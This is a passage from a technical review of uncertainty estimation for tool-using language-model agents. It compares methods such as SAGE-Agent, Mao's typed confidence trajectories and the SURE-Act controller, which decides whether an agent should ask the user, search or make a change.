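| Han and colleagues' search threshold | Selection: whether to call a tool | Token probabilities or samples, and labelled questions | GPT-3.5, question answering with search |
| TRUST | Selection: which of four kinds of action to take | Training the agent | 8 billion weights, whole conversations |
| SMARTCAL | Selection, scored against the final answer | Prompts and labelled runs | GPT-4, factual questions |
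| SAGE-Agent | Arguments | Prompts and the tool specifications | GPT-4o, 652 requests, 92 tools |
| Deng and colleagues' clarifier | The user's goal, including the arguments | Training a second model | DeepSeek-V3.2, 165 retail and airline tasks |
| Greedy negative log-likelihood | Whole call | Token probabilities | 12 billion weights, 1,240 single requests |
| Semantic entropy over calls | Whole call | Ten samples | The same |
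| MICE | Whole call | Model internals and labelled calls | 8 billion weights, 50 tools |
| Healy and colleagues' classifier | Whole call | Model internals and labelled calls | 20 billion weights, 2,411 calls |
| *Tools in the Loop* | Tool noise plus interpretation | Samples, and the tool's own probabilities | 8 billion weights, one tool per question |
| Calibration Agentic RL | Final answer after tool use | Training the agent | 7 billion weights, search questions |
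| Yagubyan's similarity scores | Selection and arguments, across repeated runs | Repeated runs | GPT-4.1 and five others, 19 office tasks |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | Whole run | Token probabilities and labelled runs | GPT-4.1, GAIA tasks |
| AUQ | Whole run | Prompts | Household and shopping tasks of up to 50 steps |
| SAUP | Whole run | Token probabilities and a second model | GPT-4o, question answering |
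| UProp | Whole run | Many samples per step | 144 Linux tasks |

No method in the table gives separate scores for tool selection, arguments and interpretation on the same runs. Yagubyan comes closest, with one score for tool sequences and another for arguments, but the argument score also falls when the tools differ. None of the selection methods checks its scores against labels showing which tools on a long list were acceptable. Interpretation is covered least well, because *Tools in the Loop* combines interpretation uncertainty with tool noise.

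In their survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that most of the methods they reviewed help an agent decide whether to call a tool, but not what to do when the output is uncertain or wrong.

A developer's access to the model also limits what she can measure. If the provider returns no token probabilities, she can still use stated confidence, repeated runs, or SAGE-Agent's analysis of blank parameters. The methods that examine a single call most closely need an open model, and their tests used models with at most 20 billion weights. Researchers tested some methods that don't need a model's internals on stronger models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but those models are also now well behind the best.

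### Uncertainty inside and outside the agent

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates uncertainty in the agent's own actions from uncertainty in what tools and users return. Lin and colleagues credit it with the first general formulation of uncertainty for agents.

The chain rule of entropy gives one way to write this split for a run of $T$ steps. If $A_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$, $O_t$ is what comes back, and $h_t$ stands for everything before that step, then

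$$H(A_{1:T},O_{1:T}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(A_t \mid h_t) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(O_t \mid h_t,A_t)$$

Suppose a customer asks to cancel a booking and is equally likely to mean either of two. One agent picks one at random and cancels it. Its action has one bit of uncertainty, and the system's confirmation adds none. Another agent always asks which booking she means, then cancels that one. Its actions have no uncertainty given the conversation so far, but her reply has one bit. The total uncertainty is one bit in both runs, but the first agent is right half the time, while the second is always right if she answers correctly. A developer can tell the two agents apart only by looking at where the uncertainty arises.

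This split is still too coarse to show what needs fixing. Tool selection, arguments and conclusions all count as the agent's own actions. The customer's reply and a randomly corrupted booking record both count as outside uncertainty, although the reply helps the agent and the corrupted record misleads it.

Oh and colleagues compare three families of estimators and analyse four difficulties specific to agents, with numerical results on *τ²-bench*. In that benchmark, the user and the agent must coordinate actions in a shared environment, so both the user and the tools are sources of uncertainty. Lin and colleagues note that the framework has no categories for abstaining, handing over to a human, or training an agent with uncertainty in mind. It is mainly a way to describe and measure uncertainty, so developers need something more to decide how the agent should respond to it.

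### Does the usual two-way split suit agents?

The older split is between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or randomness. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this split doesn't suit agents that talk to users.

They argue, in part, that researchers use the same words for conflicting quantities. In the earlier example, one of two versions of a model is certain that the customer means AIXC49, and the other is certain that she means HKEG34. The formula given there measures disagreement between the versions, so it puts epistemic uncertainty at its maximum. Other researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how many versions remain plausible, and they would put it close to its minimum because only two remain. A third group measures it by how far the request is from the training data, which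 can't be determined from this example.

Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. If a researcher fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain however much data she collects. One school calls this error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while another says it isn't aleatoric, because a better choice of model would.

Aleatoric and epistemic estimates can also be nearly the same in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues that found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two across a wide range of methods. Aleatoric estimates were about as good as epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, although epistemic estimates are the ones meant for that purpose. The example Kirchhof and colleagues reproduce comes from image classification, so the correlation could be lower for agents.

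Conversation adds a further difficulty because the agent can change which uncertainty is reducible. Asking a customer which trip they mean by "my trip" will resolve an ambiguity that more training won't. An agent may also look something up, assuming it only lacks knowledge, and find that the records don't settle it. Kirchhof and colleagues propose that researchers study missing information in requests, follow-up questions, and ways to express uncertainty in words. A customer learns more from an agent that says it has found two trips in November than from one that reports a confidence of 0.5.

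Dividing a call into a tool and its arguments avoids some of these problems. Two researchers with the same tool list can agree on which tokens name the tool and which give its arguments, even if they disagree about whether more data would help.

The high correlations are a more serious warning for anyone who wants separate scores. If difficult requests raise a model's uncertainty about both the tool and the arguments, the two scores may rank requests almost identically. Healy and colleagues saw something similar when ten different summaries of a model's hidden states had nearly the same AUROC. Before relying on separate scores, a developer should check whether adding the argument score improves predictions from the tool score alone.

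### Scoring steps by type

Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, plans to separate the parts within a step and then track confidence across the run. The method divides the agent's reasoning before a call into planning, choosing a tool and constructing arguments. It computes a confidence score for each part from its token probabilities, using attention weights to leave out tokens that matter little. It combines the three scores into one raw score for the step, $c_t^{\text{raw}}$.

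The next formula mixes that score with the confidence carried over from the step before:

$$c_t = \delta\,c_t^{\text{raw}} + (1-\delta)\,c_{t-1}\,\gamma(o_{t-1})$$

The constant $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the current step counts. The discount $\gamma(o_{t-1})$ reduces the carried-over confidence when the last tool output was unexpected. To compute it, Mao sorts outputs into categories such as success, partial success, error and empty, and estimates the probability that the model gave each category before the call. The discount is $\exp(-\mathrm{CE})$, where CE is the cross-entropy between this forecast and the single category that occurred, so it equals the probability the model gave that category.

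Suppose $\delta$ is 0.4, the raw score is 0.8 and the previous confidence was 0.9. Before its last call, the model gave success a probability of 0.7 and an error 0.1. If the call succeeded, the new confidence is

$$0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.70$$

If it returned an error, the new confidence is 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the agent would become more cautious, as intended.

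However, the formula also lowers confidence after an unexpected success. If the model gave success a probability of 0.1 and the call succeeded, confidence would again fall to 0.37. Even expected successes reduce confidence unless the model predicts them with certainty. If every raw score is 0.8 and every call succeeds after a forecast of 0.7, confidence settles at 0.32 / (1 − 0.42), or 0.55. The scores would therefore need recalibrating before anyone could read them as probabilities.

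The discount also helps most with failures that are already visible. For example, a stale insurance record or the record for the wrong booking would still count as a successful lookup. Mao acknowledges that the categories are coarse and suggests that future work compare the content of the predicted and actual outputs.

Mao then labels each step with a type, such as information retrieval, computation or file access. To define the types, the method groups tool calls by name, arguments and documentation, and a language model refines the groups into six to ten types. A search program then looks for patterns in the sequence of confidence scores and labels, called a typed trajectory. The patterns are written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. A pattern might be that confidence drops below 0.5 when the agent moves from retrieving information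 to combining it. Such patterns can apply to runs of different lengths because they refer to step types rather than step numbers.

One of Mao's example rules is meant to express high confidence during retrieval, but as written it requires every step from 0 to 5 to be a retrieval step with a confidence of at least 0.6. A run with one confident calculation in that window would violate it.

The proposal's central claim is that typed trajectories predict failure better than untyped ones. Mao hasn't tested this yet. The planned test would run the same pattern search with and without type labels on three tool-use benchmarks. The preliminary results cover other matters:

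| Preliminary result | What Mao reports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying confidence across reasoning steps, Qwen3-8B | ECE of 0.036 and 0.051 on two reasoning benchmarks, against 0.101 and 0.064 for the best alternative | The tests involved no tools |
| Searching for patterns in confidence | Best or second-best ECE in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset | The tests involved reasoning without tools |
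| Grouping the states of 3,135 agent runs | AUROC of 0.935 for unsafe runs on one benchmark and 0.879 for failed runs on another | The method used no confidence scores |
| Comparing two ToolBench runs | A drop in confidence from 0.95 to 0.61 in the run that failed | The rule used no type labels |

The successful ToolBench run had an average confidence of 0.934 and a minimum of 0.88, while the failed run had an average of 0.884 and a minimum of 0.61. A suitable threshold on the average or the minimum alone would have separated the two runs, so they don't show that patterns are better than simple scores, either.

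The grouping results suggest that Mao's planned test needs another control that uses the type labels without any confidence scores. On the safety benchmark, just counting how often each kind of state occurred gave an AUROC of 0.911. A typed trajectory contains some of the same information, so it could beat an untyped one only because certain kinds of tool appear more often in failed runs. If the type labels alone did as well as the full method, the confidence scores would be adding nothing.

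Success in that test wouldn't show that separating tool selection from arguments helps, because Mao merges those scores before the pattern search and the types describe each step's purpose, such as retrieval or calculation. A more direct test would keep the three scores separate and compare them with their combination.

### When equal risks need different actions

Suppose an agent is about to cancel a non-refundable booking, and there is a 40% chance that it has picked the wrong one. Now suppose it has already cancelled the booking, with the same 40% chance that it was the wrong one. A perfectly calibrated estimate of failure would be 40% in both situations, but asking the customer can prevent a mistake only in the first.

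For Lin and colleagues, the key question during a run is therefore whether what the agent does now would change the outcome. They call the corresponding quantity the intervention advantage. One way to write it, for history $h$, intervention $a$ and outcome utility $U$, is

$$\mathrm{Adv}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid h,a] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid h,\text{continue}]$$

If success scores 1, failure scores 0 and asking a question subtracts 0.05, then a question that raises the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.95 has an advantage of 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.60 = 0.30. After the irreversible cancellation, the question can't raise the chance of success, so its advantage is −0.05.

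The execution threshold described earlier partly addresses this problem by setting a higher penalty for harmful calls. But it covers only the choice between running a call and withholding it. An agent may also be able to ask a question, look something up, or make a provisional change, and the best choice depends on how each option would affect the rest of the run.

Good calibration across many tasks doesn't guarantee good choices on any one of them. Zhang, Cui and colleagues describe a 2025 result from Taubenfeld and colleagues in which confidence scores with good overall calibration often failed to distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question. For example, a score could be low on hard questions and high on easy ones, yet be the same for every attempt at a given question. An agent deciding between asking and cancelling has the same difficulty, because it needs to compare the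 actions available at that moment.

### Learning from actions the agent didn't take

A record of an ordinary run shows what followed the agent's action, but not what would have followed a different one. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026; a different group from the Liu and colleagues who developed ProbeCal) tried the alternatives in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for multi-turn tasks. They saved the environment's state at 1,036 decision points. At each one, they made a copy for every permitted kind of action, forced the agent to take that action for one turn, and then let it finish on its own.

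| Kind of action | Outcomes recorded |
|---|---|
| Ask the user | 1,028 |
| Search without changing anything | 1,008 |
| Make a reversible change | 861 |
| Make an irreversible change | 218 |

The 3,115 outcomes came from 378 tasks in 82 families of related tasks, with Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion weights as the agents. Liu and colleagues gave each outcome a utility:

$$y = s - \lambda c - \eta r$$

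Here $s$ measures task success, $c$ is the cost of the interaction, and $r$ is 1 if the environment accepted an irreversible action without the required authorisation (called a critical error) and 0 otherwise. If both weights are 1, an agent that asks which booking to cancel and then succeeds at a cost of 0.3 scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. An agent that cancels the wrong booking without authorisation at a cost of 0.1 scores 0 − 0.1 − 1 = −1.1.

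SURE-Act is a controller with 1.7 billion weights, trained on these outcomes. It reads the last twelve turns, predicts success, cost and critical error for each permitted kind of action, and selects the kind with the highest predicted utility. The agent doesn't change and still writes the question or tool call.

Part of the training teaches the controller to rank actions at the same decision point. If action $a$ had a higher observed utility than action $b$ by a gap of $g$, and the controller predicts utilities $\hat Q_a$ and $\hat Q_b$, the loss is

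$$\max\{0,\; g - (\hat Q_a - \hat Q_b)\}$$

If asking beat cancelling by 0.3 but the predictions differ by only 0.1, the loss is 0.2. The loss is zero when the predicted gap is at least 0.3. Adding this term improved the utility of the chosen actions by an average of 0.031 across 330 train-test splits of the task families.

When Liu and colleagues ran the agents from start to finish, SURE-Act also raised the overall score on ToolSandbox. The table shows the average gains with their standard errors.

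| Tasks and agent | Gain | Splits with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Development families, Qwen3 8B | 0.034 ± 0.008 | 20 of 22 |
| Unseen families, Qwen3 4B | 0.058 ± 0.010 | 20 of 22 |
| Unseen families, Qwen3 8B | 0.022 ± 0.009 | 18 of 21 |
| Unseen families, Qwen3 14B | 0.025 ± 0.010 | 17 of 20 |

These standard errors make the results look more certain than they are, because the 22 splits reuse the same task families and so aren't independent tests. When Liu and colleagues resampled whole families, the 95% intervals for the 4B and 8B agents on unseen families included zero, and the gain from the ranking term became less conclusive.

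The labels are also noisy. Each comes from a single continuation, and across three rounds of labelling, the best action changed at 345 of the 725 decision points the rounds shared (48%), even though the agents ran at temperature zero.

Liu and colleagues prove that using a single continuation for each action can make the ranking term train the controller to rank the wrong action higher. For example, cancelling immediately might turn out 0.1 better than asking in 80% of runs and 1.0 worse in the other 20%. Asking is then better by 0.12 on average, but the expected ranking loss is lowest when the controller predicts that cancelling is better by 0.1, the more common result. Averaging several continuations for each action before training would reduce this problem, which matters most for rare, serious errors. Critical errors did become more common with SURE-Act in every final evaluation that reported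 them. Liu and colleagues describe their result as one about task competence, not safety.

### Did the uncertainty scores lead to good decisions?

SURE-Act scored 0.151 higher than a decision rule adapted from SAGE-Agent and 0.144 higher than one adapted from Calibrate-Then-Act, a method for judging whether further exploration is worthwhile. The evidence for these gains is stronger, because both 95% intervals excluded zero even after resampling by family. But the comparisons used adapted rules within one framework, not the complete original systems.

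Much of SURE-Act's advantage probably comes from intervening less often. The two adapted rules overrode the agent at every decision point, while SURE-Act did so at 19% of them. Its stopping rule returns control to the agent once the same kind of action has been selected three times in a row. Without that rule, SURE-Act intervened 93% of the time and lowered the agent's score by 0.071. Together, these figures suggest that SURE-Act without its stopping rule would have led the adapted rules by only about 0.04 or 0.05.

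Changing the stopping rule gave a similar result. On unseen families, the gain was 0.036 when control returned to the agent after two identical choices, 0.023 after three, 0.004 after four and −0.007 after five. The controller learned from single interventions followed by the agent's usual behaviour, so it had no training data on the effects of repeated interventions. Liu and colleagues couldn't establish that the controller's learned choices improved the score more than a fixed schedule of actions with a similar rate of intervention.

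In a separate comparison using the recorded outcomes, each method made one choice, with no stopping rule. The table shows how far four common approaches were above or below the best single action for each split, with and without costs.

| Basis for the decision | Without costs | With costs |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −0.011 | +0.002 |
| Token entropy | −0.009 | −0.006 |
| Agreement among samples | −0.007 | −0.007 |
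| Asking a model to choose | −0.002 | −0.003 |

SURE-Act scored +0.009, the best of 18 methods, and the adapted SAGE-Agent rule scored −0.055. Only three methods beat the best single action. Always searching scored −0.007, the same as agreement among samples. Liu and colleagues found that unsuccessful methods tended to choose one action nearly all the time. Accounting for costs improved the results from stated confidence more than switching to another uncertainty score did. All these differences are small. SURE-Act's lead over the alternatives was not conclusive after resampling by family, and it had no established advantage in this test on the 89 unseen families.

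The comparison doesn't show that uncertainty scores are useless for decisions. A score can work well for choosing which question to ask but poorly for deciding whether to ask one. SAGE-Agent, for example, estimates uncertainty about missing arguments, while the ToolSandbox controller has to choose among four kinds of action in a wide range of situations.

### One controller or separate scores?

One advantage of a learned controller is that it can take recoverability into account. Its training data show whether asking, searching or changing something led to a better outcome, even if nobody can identify the faulty part of the original plan. It also doesn't need a human to label each tool, argument and conclusion. SURE-Act, trained only on data from the two larger agents, also improved the 4-billion-weight agent's average score.

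These advantages depend on being able to copy the environment and try every action. A developer can do that in a simulated airline, but she can't cancel a real customer's ticket to test whether that was the right action. The data are also thinnest for irreversible actions, which account for 218 of the 3,115 outcomes. Only about eight of those 218 involved a critical error.

SURE-Act also makes only part of the decision. If it selects an irreversible action, the agent still has to choose the tool and supply the booking code. A separate argument score could flag an uncertain code, which SURE-Act doesn't check. If SURE-Act selects a question, a score like SAGE-Agent's could help decide whether to ask about the date or the airport. Li and Li's experiment with Phi-3.5 provides some evidence for matching the response to the error, since corrections helped when they matched the type of error and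 did harm when they didn't.

But separate scores can be redundant or mislead developers about the cause of the uncertainty. When an agent chooses a tool and its arguments together while reasoning, uncertainty about an argument may come from a bad choice of tool. If the developer handles each score independently, the agent could ask the user for a booking code when it shouldn't be cancelling anything.

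One kind of separation helped in SURE-Act. Predicting success, cost and critical errors separately, instead of predicting utility as a single number, improved the utility of its choices by 0.008. These are consequences of an action rather than parts of a tool call. Separate predictions also let a developer raise the penalty for critical errors without retraining everything, although the ranking term was trained with the original weights and might need retraining.

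The two approaches can be combined by giving a controller the part-by-part scores as extra inputs. To test whether these scores help, researchers could train one controller on the conversation alone, another with a score for the whole call added, and a third with separate tool, argument and interpretation scores. All three should intervene equally often, and each action's label should average several continuations. If the third controller chose better actions on unseen task families without making more critical errors, that would be direct evidence that separating the parts improves decisions.
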